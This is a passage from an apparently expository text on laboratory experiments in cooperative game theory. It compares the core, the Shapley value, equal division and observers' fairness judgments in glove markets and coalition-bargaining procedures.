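Only 60 of the 500 agreements gave the right-shoe owner 99 points or more, so the core was a poor forecast of the typical deal. The Shapley value came much closer to the averages over all groups, partly because those averages combine groups that could send messages with groups that could not. With seven players, the Shapley value of 85.7 lies between the results for the two kinds of group, about 7 to 10 points from each. The Shapley value also describes only the average over many deals. In 473 of the 500 agreements, the right-shoe owner dealt with a single partner and everybody else got nothing.

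The core better predicted where bargaining was heading. Without messages, the right-shoe owner's average rose from 71 points in the first deal to 87 in the tenth, and in the seven-player groups it rose from 73 to 99.6. The left-shoe owners were undercutting one another, as defenders of the core would expect. With messages, the average rose only from 71 to 73. Many messages urged the left-shoe owners to stand together, and one read, "Everyone propose a 20-point-each agreement. It's for our own good!" In groups of five and seven, the right-shoe owner got less where players sent more such messages.

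These appeals rarely led to an agreement that included everyone, which happened only 17 times. They seem to have worked by making the right-shoe owner ask for less. Edgeworth expected such a gain from combining, but the core does not account for it.

The students received course credit for taking part, so they may not have cared much about the points. Four times, a right-shoe owner asked for almost nothing, and Murnighan and Roth replaced those deals with later ones. Their two earlier studies had similar results, with averages of about 65 points in groups of three and 89 in groups of seven to twelve.

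### Letting another player divide the money

People who will bargain with each other again have a further reason to share. Nash (2008), in *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games*, described cooperation as a process in which one player accepts another as an agent. *The Agencies Method for Coalition Formation in Experimental Games* (Nagel, Nash and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment on this process in which groups of three played the same game 40 times. In each round, players could hand over their power to another player, and the final agent divided the coalition's earnings however he or she liked.

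The method often led all three players to cooperate. When the strongest player was the agent, the split in a single round was often close to the Shapley value and the nucleolus. Over all 40 rounds, though, the players' payoffs differed little, and equal division best described about 80% of the groups. Players tended to vote selfish agents out, and they answered aggressive demands with aggressive demands of their own. Weak players could withhold their votes, which gave them power that the coalition worths do not reflect.

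Equal division in this experiment does not prove that the players thought it fair. An agent may share equally to be chosen again, or take a large share to punish an earlier agent. Finding out what people think is fair requires asking someone with nothing to gain.

### What outside observers call fair

In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (2020), de Clippel and Rozen asked 286 observers to divide the earnings of three other people in seven games. The observers' own pay did not depend on the division. In one version, the three recipients had won objects by answering trivia questions, and the worth of a coalition was the value of what its members could assemble, such as a bicycle from a frame and two wheels. In another, the recipients got the same objects at random. In both versions, one observer's choice determined how much real money each recipient received. In the third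 version, the recipients were three imaginary musicians.

In one of the games, the musicians earn 900 dollars as a trio. Musicians 1 and 2 could earn 800 as a duo, 1 and 3 could earn 600, and 2 and 3 could earn 400. This is the three-firm game with M = 45, with the firms in reverse order and every worth multiplied by 20. To make the versions comparable, the table multiplies the amounts in the trivia and random versions by ten:

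| Division | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Shapley value | 400 | 300 | 200 |
| Core and nucleolus | 500 | 300 | 100 |
| Observers' average, trivia | 340 | 290 | 269 |
| Observers' average, random | 338 | 300 | 262 |
| Observers' average, musicians | 374 | 296 | 231 |

The averages lie between equal division and the Shapley value, as they did in the other games where the players' positions differed. De Clippel and Rozen found that a fixed mixture of the two fitted the averages closely. The weight on the Shapley value was 0.37 in the trivia and random versions and 0.61 for the musicians. Whether the recipients had earned their objects made almost no difference, perhaps because the observers did not know how hard the questions were.

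The axioms help explain why a mixture fits. On average, the observers treated interchangeable players equally and gave more to players who added more, and their choices were close to additive. De Clippel and Rozen prove that, in three-player games where nobody can earn anything alone, every efficient, symmetric and additive rule is a combination of equal division and the Shapley value, with weights that add up to 1. The observers broke the null player axiom. When players 1 and 2 could make 60 together and player 3 added nothing, player 3 still received about 11 in the trivia version and 13 in the random one. The third musician in the same position received 95 out of 600. Between 27% and 35% of observers, depending on the version, gave this player nothing.

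Observers disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. In the trivia version, the share of observers who split equally ranged from 18% to 65% across the six games where the players' positions differed. In one of the musicians' games, 21 of the 85 observers chose the only division in the core. The mixture best described 93% of the individuals in the trivia version, but its weight can be fitted to each person, which gives it an advantage over the nucleolus.

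One of the seven games was the three-player glove market. The observers gave the indispensable player 44% of the total in the trivia version, 46% in the random version and 54% when the players were musicians. In Murnighan and Roth's groups of three, this player got 58% when players could send messages and 68% when they could not. The studies used different people and rules, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that people in a strong position can get more than bystanders think they should, and that the Shapley value describes the bargaining in this game better than it describes opinions about fairness.

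### Which coalition forms

In many experiments the players do not form the grand coalition. Wissink, van Beest and colleagues (2021), in *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation*, confirmed in a laboratory and on two online platforms that coalitions often exclude the player with the most resources. Strong players claimed a larger share, which made them less attractive partners, and weak players expected this and approached each other from the start. In the parliament where any two of three parties can pass a law, for example, the largest party might ask for a share in proportion to its seats. The other two would then do better without it.

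Collins and Etemadidavan (2022), in *Humans and the core partition*, looked only at who joined whom. Participants played 62 trials of two glove games in a computer simulation, and coalitions consistent with the core formed about 42% of the time.

The bargaining procedures for the Shapley value make a stronger prediction. Chessa and colleagues compared two procedures in which all the players should reach an agreement and receive the Shapley value on average. The first was the version of the Hart and Mas-Colell procedure where a refusal always removes the proposer. In the second, proposed by Eyal Winter in 1994, players take turns to announce how much they want for joining a coalition, and a player whose demand is compatible with earlier ones can close a coalition at once.

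The researchers recruited 176 students in Osaka, 80 for the first procedure and 96 for the second. Each student played four four-player games twice, with new partners each time, and received cash for two of the eight rounds. Everyone who could add something joined a single coalition in 62% of cases under the Hart and Mas-Colell procedure, but in only 40% under Winter's. Under Winter's procedure, groups most often failed to do this because some players closed a smaller coalition before the fourth had spoken.

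When everybody joined, the ranking of the two procedures reversed. Under Winter's procedure, average payoffs were statistically indistinguishable from the Shapley value in three of the four games. Under the Hart and Mas-Colell procedure, payoffs were closer to equal division than to the theoretical outcome in three games. In three games, these proposers asked for only 35% to 67% of the advantage that the theory gives them, and in the fourth they asked for none of it. Their offers became more equal after a refusal. In the game where one player adds nothing, the others seemed reluctant to offer that player zero, as the outside observers had been.

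All four games are convex, so the Shapley value is always in the core. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would accept the Shapley value when a smaller group could do better by leaving.

In *An Experimental Nash Program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023), players no longer took turns. Another 344 students played the same games and could make, change or withdraw offers or demands at any time for at least five minutes. Some of them could also chat. The next table gives the percentage of groups in which all four players formed one coalition. In the basic game, the four can make 100 together and no trio can make more than 60. In the doubled game, every coalition is worth twice as much. In the third game, the four can make 200, but players 2, 3 and 4 can make 160 without player 1.

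| Procedure | Basic game | Doubled game | Strong trio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 48% | 44% | 13% |
| Hart and Mas-Colell | 63% | 75% | 48% |
| Free demands, no chat | 86% | 66% | 48% |
| Free demands, chat | 81% | 83% | 62% |
| Free offers, no chat | 77% | 80% | 52% |
| Free offers, chat | 93% | 81% | 74% |

Being able to revise an offer helped most groups agree, and the difference between offers and demands largely disappeared. Chat also made equal division more common, which fits Murnighan and Roth's finding that messages helped weaker players. Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues tried three versions of Winter's procedure, with different numbers of rounds and costs of delay, and obtained similar outcomes, although these differences matter in theory. *The Effect of Choosing a Proposer through a Bidding Procedure* (2022) tested an auction for the right to propose and found the simpler Hart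 and Mas-Colell procedure more efficient.

A pull towards equal splits may also explain the last column. In the first two games, an equal split gives each player more than any smaller group could earn per head. In the third, it gives each player 50, while the other three players could earn 53 each without player 1. Sequential bargaining models in which patient players get nearly equal shares imply that the full group will not always form in such a game. In all six procedures, the full group formed less often in this game than in the other two. Under Winter's procedure, the other three players formed a coalition without player 1 in 27 of the 48 groups.

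All four players could have gained by staying together. The Shapley value gives player 1 about 22 of the 200, which leaves about 178 for the others, more than the 160 they can make as a trio. But if the others expect to give player 1 an equal share of 50, they would keep only 150 and do better as a trio. The games differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not prove that this expectation kept the four from staying together.

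Equal division does not explain all the results. The right-shoe owner in a group of seven averaged 79 points even when the others could send messages, far more than half of a pair's earnings. The observers, who had no reason to bargain, gave more to players who added more value.

Players also have less scope to equalise payoffs when they cannot share money. In *An Experimental Test of the Core*, groups chose a policy by majority rule and could not pay one another. Each player's payoff depended on how close the chosen policy was to their favourite. The researchers ran five games with five people and twelve with three. Where a core existed, the outcomes strongly supported it as a prediction.
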